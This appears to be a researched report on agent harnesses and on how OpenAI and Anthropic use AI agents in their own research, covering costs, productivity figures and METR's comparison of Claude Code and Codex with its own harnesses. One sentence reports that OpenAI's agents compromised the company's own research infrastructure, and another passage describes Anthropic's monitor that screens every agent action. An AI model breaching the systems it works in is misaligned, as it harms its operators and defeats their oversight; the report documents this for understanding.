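# Internal and public agent harnesses for automated AI research

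## What an agent harness does and how two harnesses can be compared

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it can't open a file, start a job on a computing cluster or retain what it wrote a minute ago. An agent harness is the software that supplies those abilities. It assembles the model's input, carries out the commands in the model's replies, feeds the results back and decides when to stop. The model and harness together make up an agent. Many researchers call a harness a "scaffold".

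OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop leading models, use agents heavily in their own research and report large gains. Outsiders can buy some harnesses (Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI) and download others for free (OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent). A developer's own staff may use the same product, a newer version of it, or a harness that outsiders never see. Whether an outside researcher with the same model and a public harness can get as much research done depends on how much the harness contributes, and the harness is only one of several differences between researchers inside and outside these companies.

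### One task, step by step

Suppose a team upgrades its software, its training runs start to crash, and a researcher asks an agent to find out why.

The harness first builds the prompt. Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, lists the parts of its prompt in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*: general instructions, a definition of every tool, a note on which folders the agent may change and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and last, the researcher's request.

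The model's reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. Here the first tool call might be a command that prints the end of the crash log. The harness checks the command against the user's permission settings, runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at step 30 its only information about this crash is the text the harness supplies at that step.

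Although the harness sends everything again each time, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. Bolin says that this keeps the computation needed to run the model roughly proportional to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Reuse requires an exact match, and an early version of Codex's support for plug-in tools broke the match by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. A bug like that reduces the number of steps a given budget covers, even though the model is unchanged.

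As the agent reads more log files, the prompt approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, its context window. Codex and Claude Code then both "compact" the conversation, replacing the older part with something shorter. This can lose details. Anthropic warns in its Agent SDK documentation that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive, and tells users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request. In the crash task, the agent might lose the instruction "ignore node 14, it has a known hardware fault" and spend an hour on node 14. Another way to save room is to use a subagent, a separate model session that could read ten thousand lines of log in its own context window and return only a summary.

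If the agent now suspects a debugging flag, the obvious check is to start one job with the flag and one without. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the loop as gathering context, acting and verifying, but in an ordinary session, whether verification happens is largely up to the model. A harness can also force the check by running a test itself and accepting "done" only if the test passes.

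In both products, the loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a normal session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Programmers who use the Agent SDK can also set hard caps on the number of turns and on spending. In Anthropic's worked example of a four-turn bug fix, a cap of two turns would be too low, because the run would end before the agent edits anything.

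All of this assumes that the agent can read the cluster's logs and start jobs. Without that access, the researcher has to paste in an excerpt from the log, launch a test of the cause the agent suggests, wait for it to finish, and paste in the result. The agent's guesses may be just as good, but each one has to wait for the researcher to test it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a real case of the version with access. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The company says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days. The company chose the example and made the estimate itself, and it doesn't report a run of the same incident without cluster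 access, so readers can't tell how much of the saving came from the access.

Claude Code can run any command that its user could run in the terminal, so it is a bit misleading to think of access to a compute cluster as a feature of the harness. An Anthropic engineer can use Claude Code to reach Anthropic's cluster, but an outsider running the same program can reach only a laptop or whatever computers they rent.

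### Why small differences can compound

A research task may take dozens or hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. If the harness catches and repairs half of the errors, the success rate rises to 99% per step and about 61% for the whole task. For a 200-step task, the success rate is 1.8% without the repairs and 13% with them, so the better harness finishes more than seven times as many tasks.

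This toy model leaves out a lot. Real errors aren't independent, because an agent that misreads the task at step 3 carries that mistake into later steps, and a check that relies on the same model may repeat it. Many errors aren't fatal, because the model detects them later without help. Checks cost money and raise false alarms. Catching half of the errors is plausible when failures are obvious, as with a crashed job, but much less plausible when the failure is a reasonable-looking but wrong interpretation of an experiment.

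Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use the term "control lag" for the number of steps between when a harness detects a problem and when a correction reaches the model. During those steps, the agent keeps building on a false result. For example, if a test job never started and the agent reads its empty log as "no crash", it may wrongly rule out the flag that causes the crash and move on.

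The arithmetic is also the same if the extra percentage point comes from a better model, so it doesn't by itself favour working on harnesses. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the choice of harness often changes the score at least as much as the choice of model, because a better model makes fewer errors but the harness handles the errors that still occur. But the SWE-agent team, which built one of the first coding agents in 2024, reports that a year later models had improved so much that many of the special tools in its original harness were no longer necessary.

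Starace (2026) tested a version of this disagreement in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a more structured harness. The study covered only one benchmark and five models, but its result makes it risky to assume that better models will erase the differences between harnesses.

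### Four kinds of harness

The simplest kind of harness is a minimal loop. The standard example is Mini-SWE-agent, which has the command line as its only tool and appends each step to one unbroken history. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex add compaction, permission settings, subagents, and a way for the user to interrupt and redirect the work. An agent development kit offers similar features as components for programmers. Anthropic's Agent SDK runs the same loop as Claude Code and lets a team choose the tools, set limits, and insert its own code before or after any tool call. It is probably the natural starting point for an outside group that wants a harness close to what AI developers have.

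The last kind is the internal platform, where a developer connects a harness to its own cluster, experiment records, code review and monitoring. Outsiders know these platforms only from the companies' descriptions. Anthropic mentions one component, an automated Claude reviewer that reads each proposed change to the company's code before it is merged.

Public harnesses vary a good deal in design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, found that 7 mainly use a plain loop of reasoning and acting. The rest range from fixed pipelines with no feedback to tree search over many courses of action.

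There is some dispute about what counts as an agent harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires four things: a loop, tools that can change something in the outside world, selection of context by its content, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. This definition usefully excludes the "evaluation harness", a program that runs agents through a benchmark and marks the results. Read strictly, it might also exclude mini-SWE-agent, which appends to its context without selecting anything. That would be awkward, because SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms.

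### Five differences between inside and outside

When a developer reports that its researchers have sped up, at least five things separate those researchers from an outsider with a subscription.

1. The model version. Staff use new models before release. A chart in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows spending on agents per researcher climbing steeply from late July, and Willison (2026), who writes a weblog on software and AI, guesses that this is when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed it.
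2. The harness. Anthropic describes its researchers' work in terms of Claude Code sessions, so the gap in harnesses may be small there. OpenAI mentions Codex, but adds that its staff's tools change quickly and that its figures don't cover all of them.
3. The token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers meter and price a model's work. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, now gets through more than $600 of them a day at public prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, which few academic groups could pay for each member.
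4. The connection to research systems. OpenAI's staff say, anecdotally, that agents are especially good at sorting out problems with internal research infrastructure. An outsider doesn't have that infrastructure, for better or worse.
5. Human steering. In OpenAI's data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A colleague who helped to build the system in question probably gives better corrections than a stranger to it would.

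### Holding the model fixed

Write *P*(*m*, *h*, *b*, *c*, *s*) for the research that one person completes in a week with model *m*, harness *h*, budget *b*, connections *c* and steering *s*. A comparison between a developer's researcher and an outsider changes all five at once. The contribution of an internal harness *h*′ over a public harness *h* is

*P*(*m*, *h*′, *b*, *c*, *s*) − *P*(*m*, *h*, *b*, *c*, *s*)

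with everything except the harness the same on both sides. If the model changes too, no amount of analysis afterwards can say which of the two did the work. The answer also depends on where the other four sit. A harness that coordinates forty agents is worth nothing to somebody who can pay for one.

Benchmarks have a smaller version of the same problem, because every score depends on both the model and the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept two remedies. One is to run every model in the same harness, as SWE-bench does with mini-SWE-agent. This ranks the models but gives no information about harnesses. The other is to run every model in every harness, which shows the effect of each and whether some models suit some harnesses. For comparing internal and public harnesses, the useful part of the second approach is the fixed-model comparison, which runs one model on the same tasks in two or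 more harnesses.

Even this can mislead, as Starace's experiment shows. He ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Changing only the harness moved a model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, which affected the two structured harnesses much more than the simple one. With those runs counted as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple harness also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The experiment is a fair enough comparison of three complete packages, but it can't show that planning ahead beats improvising, because the tools changed along with the planning.

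Unequal budgets distort comparisons in a similar way. Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time. With three independent attempts and a reliable test to pick out a success, the figure rises to 78%. If one harness allows three attempts and another allows only one, the first will seem better designed even though most of the difference comes from the extra attempts. A strictly equal budget, however, penalises a harness built to use more tokens well. Reporting scores at several budgets avoids this problem. Comparisons of prompts should distinguish general instructions, which are part of the harness, from hints about the particular task, such as "Check which flags the last upgrade changed", which would help a lot in the crash example.

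A harness update can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, so a fair test also has to fix the harness version. Samples are often very small, too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold difference between two coding harnesses with the same model, 2% against 12%, which on 50 tasks would be one task solved against six.

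Most of these problems stem from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. This work covers prompts, tools, budget and harness design, and evaluators rarely put equal effort into each model. Starace notes that METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. For this reason, METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. A developer that has spent months tuning a harness for its own model should beat an outsider's first attempt, but a few weeks of work might close the gap.

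### The question in testable form

An internal harness could be compared with a public one by giving two groups of equally skilled researchers the same model, tasks, token budget, cluster access and rules about when a person may step in. One group would work in the developer's internal harness and the other in the best public one. The test would measure whether the first group produces more correct, finished results per person per week, by a margin larger than the variation between repeated runs. Outsiders can't test the internal harness, but they can compare public harnesses with one another, or run a model in their own harness and compare the score with the developer's. If the public harness performs about as well in such tests, the case for a large internal advantage has to rest on the other four differences.

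The answer matters in practice to safety researchers outside the developers. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, and if so, people who can use one will do much more safety work than those who can't. Outsiders can build and share a better harness if most of the advantage lies there, but if it lies in early access to models, compute or access to research systems, engineering won't help much and they will need money or agreements with the developers. The answer also affects how well outsiders can judge the pace of automation, because testing a model in a poor harness makes it look weaker than it is in its developer's hands. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy,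 voluntary releases of information from companies".

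## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about agents in their own research

Most of what outsiders know about agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from documents the companies published in June and September 2026, and from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data for its assessment. The figures show very heavy use of agents and probably a real speed-up. They include no comparison of an internal harness with a public one, but they give some idea of how much of the gain an outsider could buy.

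### Agent time and experiments at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

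OpenAI's broadest figure is 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday across its whole research organisation in mid-August, counting every eight hours of agent runtime as one workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and explains that subagents and parallel sessions all count. A researcher could roughly match that average by running three agents through the working day or one agent day and night. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the people worked.

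Agent-hours measure how long agents work rather than what they accomplish. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong theory about a crashed job adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing the job, and a harness that did the same work in half the time would lower the total. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts the time an agent spends waiting for a training job to finish.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI says the rise correlates with the adoption of Codex, but adds that its available computing power has also grown significantly. More computing power allows more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects. The count also does not distinguish experiments by purpose. Most of the GPUs used for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class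 models between 20 July and 6 August were used to test new safety and security measures, which OpenAI introduced after its agents compromised its own research infrastructure.

OpenAI measures success by having an agent classify past sessions by outcome and by how long a human would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although people still intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably removes many open-ended ones, where it is hard to tell whether the agent got the right answer. OpenAI also doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from a complete change of plan, so the intervention figure gives little idea of how much of a researcher's time steering takes.

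OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Use grew in every category between January and August. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown noticeably since then. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share.

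The most convincing evidence in the document may be a fall in requests for help. Researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't rely on one model grading another model's work. The decline probably depends on agents having access to OpenAI's internal systems, so a public harness alone wouldn't reproduce it.

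### What that much agent use would cost an outsider

OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 worth of tokens a day, or $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI reports that usage at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000 a day in mid-August, which would come to more than $1.75 million a year. Both daily figures are based on API prices, which OpenAI charges programmers who pay by the token.

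These totals assume that August's rate holds all year. The median researcher used agents only modestly in January, so their usage in 2026 has not cost $150,000.

Usage is so uneven that the average must be well above the median. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of tokens a day and the next four tenths use at least $600, the average is at least 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day, even if the bottom half use nothing. Over 250 days, that is $235,000 a year per person. A group of five would need almost $1.2 million a year for tokens alone to match that average.

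A non-profit group with four researchers and $100,000 a year for tokens could spend $100 per person each working day, a sixth of OpenAI's median. It could instead fund all four at OpenAI's median rate for about 42 days, or one person at the 90th-percentile rate for 14. A small group can probably afford one agent per member, used with some care, or a short period of heavy use on one project. It can't afford to have every member run several agents at once all year.

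The gap in useful work is probably smaller than the gap in spending. OpenAI researchers who don't pay for tokens have little reason to save them, and may start five agents on a problem that one would have solved. OpenAI's expense is also presumably below the list price, since it pays only to run the model. The company doesn't publish results by level of spending, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work the second $300 a day adds. The figures also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher".

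### Anthropic's figures on code and completed tasks

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic thinks this figure is conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated.

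A high share of the code doesn't by itself mean faster work. If Claude wrote 80% of the code at the speed at which engineers would have written it, and an engineer had to watch, nobody would gain anything. The figure that bears on speed is the amount of code per person. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The document's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead. Output per engineer was flat until 2025, so this probably doesn't change much.)

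Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic wouldn't have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes didn't save four years of labour.

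There is also a limit on how far faster coding can speed up a whole job. If a person spends a fraction *f* of their time on work that becomes *k* times faster, and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. With *k* = 8, an engineer who used to spend half their time writing code becomes about 1.8 times faster overall, and one who spent 80% of their time on it becomes 3.3 times faster. Anthropic cites the same law and says it has already run into one such bottleneck, because human review can't keep up as the company produces more code.

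Anthropic measures the quality of the work by the success rate of Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, this rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. OpenAI is less strict and can count a session as a success even if a person stepped in, so its finding that people intervened in over half of the successes is compatible with Anthropic's 76%. The tasks also differ, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move its rates in the short term. A bigger worry is that users may leave a mistake uncorrected because they overlooked it, and a Claude judge might overlook it too.

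In a smaller test of how much human steering still helps, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. However, Anthropic chose these moments because the human had done badly. At 127 other moments when the human's move was strong, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that the models can help researchers avoid many bad decisions but are still a long way from replacing them, because they rarely improve on good ones.

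### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

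In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges that having AI assess AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

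Even if the ratings were perfect, it would be hard to infer productivity from the index. Suppose a team does 100 units of work a month, none of it led by AI, then gets agents and gives them 35 units of low-priority work that it used to skip. Claude now leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, but the original 100 take as long as before. The index would also be 26% if Claude instead took over 26 of the original 100 units and freed up the people who did them. How far this applies depends on how Anthropic weights different pieces of work. The jump from under 1% is still striking and is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the rating, but it is evidence about delegation more than about output.

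### Two surveys of Anthropic's staff

Surveys that ask researchers how much faster they work are a closer measure of productivity, and Anthropic has run more than one. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would without any AI models, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought hard about biases in their answers, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considers the overall claim plausible.

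For outsiders, the baseline in that question matters as much as the answer, because a researcher with a Claude Code subscription already works with AI. If a public model in a public harness made someone three times as productive as they were without AI, an internal setup that made the same person four times as productive would add only a third. Anthropic's poll didn't measure that difference.

METR has criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February 2026 Risk Report, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used that survey for almost the opposite purpose, to support its argument that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and it found that Anthropic's summary had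 counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

Those objections don't automatically apply to the March poll, which asked a different question about a different model. The only one that clearly does is that it's hard to get well-calibrated answers from people about their own use of AI, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. If everyone overestimates by half, averaging 130 answers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it 50% too high.

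### Faster individuals and a faster company

By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not mean an equally large gain for the company.

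METR's own estimate is far lower. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

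Exaggeration by staff probably explains some of the sixfold gap, and the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes explains some more. The two figures also use different baselines. The staff compared themselves with a world without AI, while METR compared 2026 with a period in which Anthropic's researchers already used chatbots and, from early 2025, Claude Code. In addition, research output isn't the same as progress on benchmarks. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company might need to triple its research output to double its rate of progress.

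The 12-fold estimate is also for a model that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Staff worked with models of this kind while the public had older ones. The harness may also have changed between the two polls, but the reports describe only a new model. If staff are even roughly right about the direction, getting models a few months earlier could help more than anything in the harness.

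### How the internal tools differ from the ones on sale

Neither company has described its researchers' harness in detail. OpenAI names Codex once, in the remark about experiments. It attributes the gaps in its usage data to fast-changing tools, which implies that staff use something besides one stable product. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the other tools are, whether staff run the same version of Codex as customers, or whether staff get new features first.

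Anthropic discloses a little more. Its success rates and its test of next steps both come from Claude Code sessions, and *When AI builds itself* doesn't mention a separate internal build. Staff may well try new versions of Claude Code before customers do, as is common at software companies, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this or say how much earlier. It does confirm earlier access to a model, since the chart of success rates shows Mythos Preview under internal access separately from the released version.

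Besides the command-line tool, Anthropic has at least one internal platform for agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the most-used platform at any given time in August. A monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Anthropic doesn't say whether these agents run on the same loop as Claude Code, how they divide up work, or what the platform adds besides monitoring. The monitor is there for safety and, if anything, slows the agents slightly, so outsiders don't lose speed by lacking it.

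Connection to research systems is the best-documented difference. The engineer in Anthropic's account of the crashed training jobs gave Claude access to the cluster, and OpenAI's researchers now ask agents instead of colleagues about internal infrastructure. There is much less public evidence about shared records. Anthropic's agents passed findings to one another as they worked in parallel in an April experiment on an AI safety problem, but neither company says whether its researchers' everyday agents can search the results of past experiments. Such a record could be very useful because agents wouldn't have to retest ideas that had already failed for a colleague.

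Parallel agents are easier for outsiders to match. OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and the number is rising. An outsider can also run four Claude Code sessions at once, but will spend money four times as fast. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early model access and large budgets could compound a lab's lead, and neither is a property of the harness.

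The public evidence suggests that the internal tools differ from the commercial ones mainly in what they connect to and how many agents run at once, but it falls well short of showing that the harnesses are equally good. Both companies have reasons to keep improvements secret. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions because the details risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic knows something that others could copy. It could be a better harness, a training method or a way of organising work, but the redactions make it impossible to tell.

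### A software company with the commercial tools

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly careful study of agents as sold to outside customers. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. Developers used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code, both commercial coding tools, with no cap on spending. Agents built in-house arrived only near the end of the study.

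Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Since other things also changed at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred main estimate, from this comparison, is a 1.46-fold gain at April's level of use. Output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as they used the tools more.

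Even the 1.46 is uncertain, because the company didn't assign the tools at random and people who were already productive may use AI more. Two statistical methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted put the average effect at roughly 14% and 18%, and the larger estimate isn't statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending.

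The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were mostly new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A researcher who starts an experiment from scratch may therefore gain more than one who modifies a large old training system, although the study didn't look at research code.

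Some of the results closely resemble Anthropic's. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a company can evidently have AI write most of its code without access to an AI developer's internal tools. Review became the bottleneck here as well. The load per reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review grew to cover 84%. Developers had to undo changes at about the same rate as before, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues can't rule out gradual damage.

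The costs are the most useful part for an outside research group. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $41 per working day (assuming 21 a month). That is roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI's median researcher used in August. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer rose about twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. That is still very cheap compared with an engineer's salary. But if research is similar, an OpenAI researcher who uses tokens worth fifteen times as much gets far less than fifteen times the benefit.

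### Why these figures cannot be divided by one another

The eightfold rise at Anthropic and the twofold rise at a company with commercial tools are not enough to conclude that Anthropic's internal setup is about four times as good. The table lists what the main figures measure.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 | Agent runtime in eight-hour days, August 2026 | Workdays of human labour |
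| Anthropic | 8× | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 |
| Anthropic | 4× | Staff members' estimates of their own output, March 2026 | The same people without AI |
| Anthropic | 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads, August 2026 | Under 1% in February 2026 |
| METR | About 2× | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
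| He and colleagues | 2.09× | Pull requests per active developer per month, April 2026 | January to April 2025 |

Two growth rates give the ratio of today's output only if both groups started level. Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the output of one of Anthropic's engineers before and after, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ for a developer elsewhere. Then

(*A*₁/*A*₀) / (*B*₁/*B*₀) = (*A*₁/*B*₁) × (*B*₀/*A*₀)

If Anthropic's engineers had merged half as much code as the others at the start, an eightfold rise for them and a twofold rise for the others would leave them twice as productive, not four times. Neither source gives the numbers needed to settle this.

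The units differ too. Anthropic counts lines, while He and colleagues count pull requests, which got longer over the period. In their model, lines changed per developer rose about 2.2-fold at April's level of use, while pull requests rose about 1.8-fold. The choice of measure alone therefore changes the supposed advantage, which is 3.6 if both sides count lines, 3.8 with the raw rise in pull requests, and 5.5 with the preferred estimate of 1.46.

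The same problem arises within a single document. OpenAI's $600 a day can't be divided by its 24.8 agent-hours to get a price per agent-hour, because $600 is what the median researcher uses, while 24.8 hours is an average over the organisation, which a few very heavy users pull up. That division would give about $24. Average spending is at least $940 a day, so the average price is at least about $38 per agent-hour if the two averages cover the same people and tools.

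Even with matching units and baselines, the ratio would still reflect every other difference between the two groups. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its release, while the software company used whatever Anthropic was selling. The groups also differed in their budgets, the systems they had to connect to and the work they did. OpenAI or Anthropic could produce a much better number without revealing any secrets. It could ask some of its researchers to spend a month using the released model in the public version of Codex or Claude Code, with the same token budget and cluster access as their colleagues, and publish how much less they got done.

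## METR's test of Claude Code and Codex against its own harnesses

Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can test whether a model performs better in a harness its developer tuned for it than in a simple general-purpose one. METR published a test of this kind for Claude Code and Codex in February 2026. It found no clear advantage for either product over its own harnesses, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

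### How the four harnesses differ

METR does most of its measurements in two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic loop of acting and reading the result. Before every action in Triframe, an advisor subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions in parallel, and several rater subagents compare the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated one. For the crashed training job, one actor might propose rerunning the job without a suspect flag while another proposes reading the upgrade notes. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but thinks it suits reasoning models in general.

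Codex is closer to ReAct, but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs a simple loop, but it can start subagents at any point to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's harnesses do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also optimised their products for their own models, whereas METR hasn't tuned ReAct or Triframe for any model family, so it would have been reasonable to expect the products to do better.

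### How METR ran the comparison

METR scored each combination of model and harness by its time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for five hours, and is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. To find the horizon, METR runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

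*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ)

where *H* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H*, the formula gives 50%.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In January, METR (2026) had estimated time horizons of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, using a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does the opposite, so METR was probably comparing each product with the stronger of its own two harnesses for that model.

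Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of harness. METR modified Claude Code and Codex slightly, adding automatic retries for model requests that timed out and messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left.

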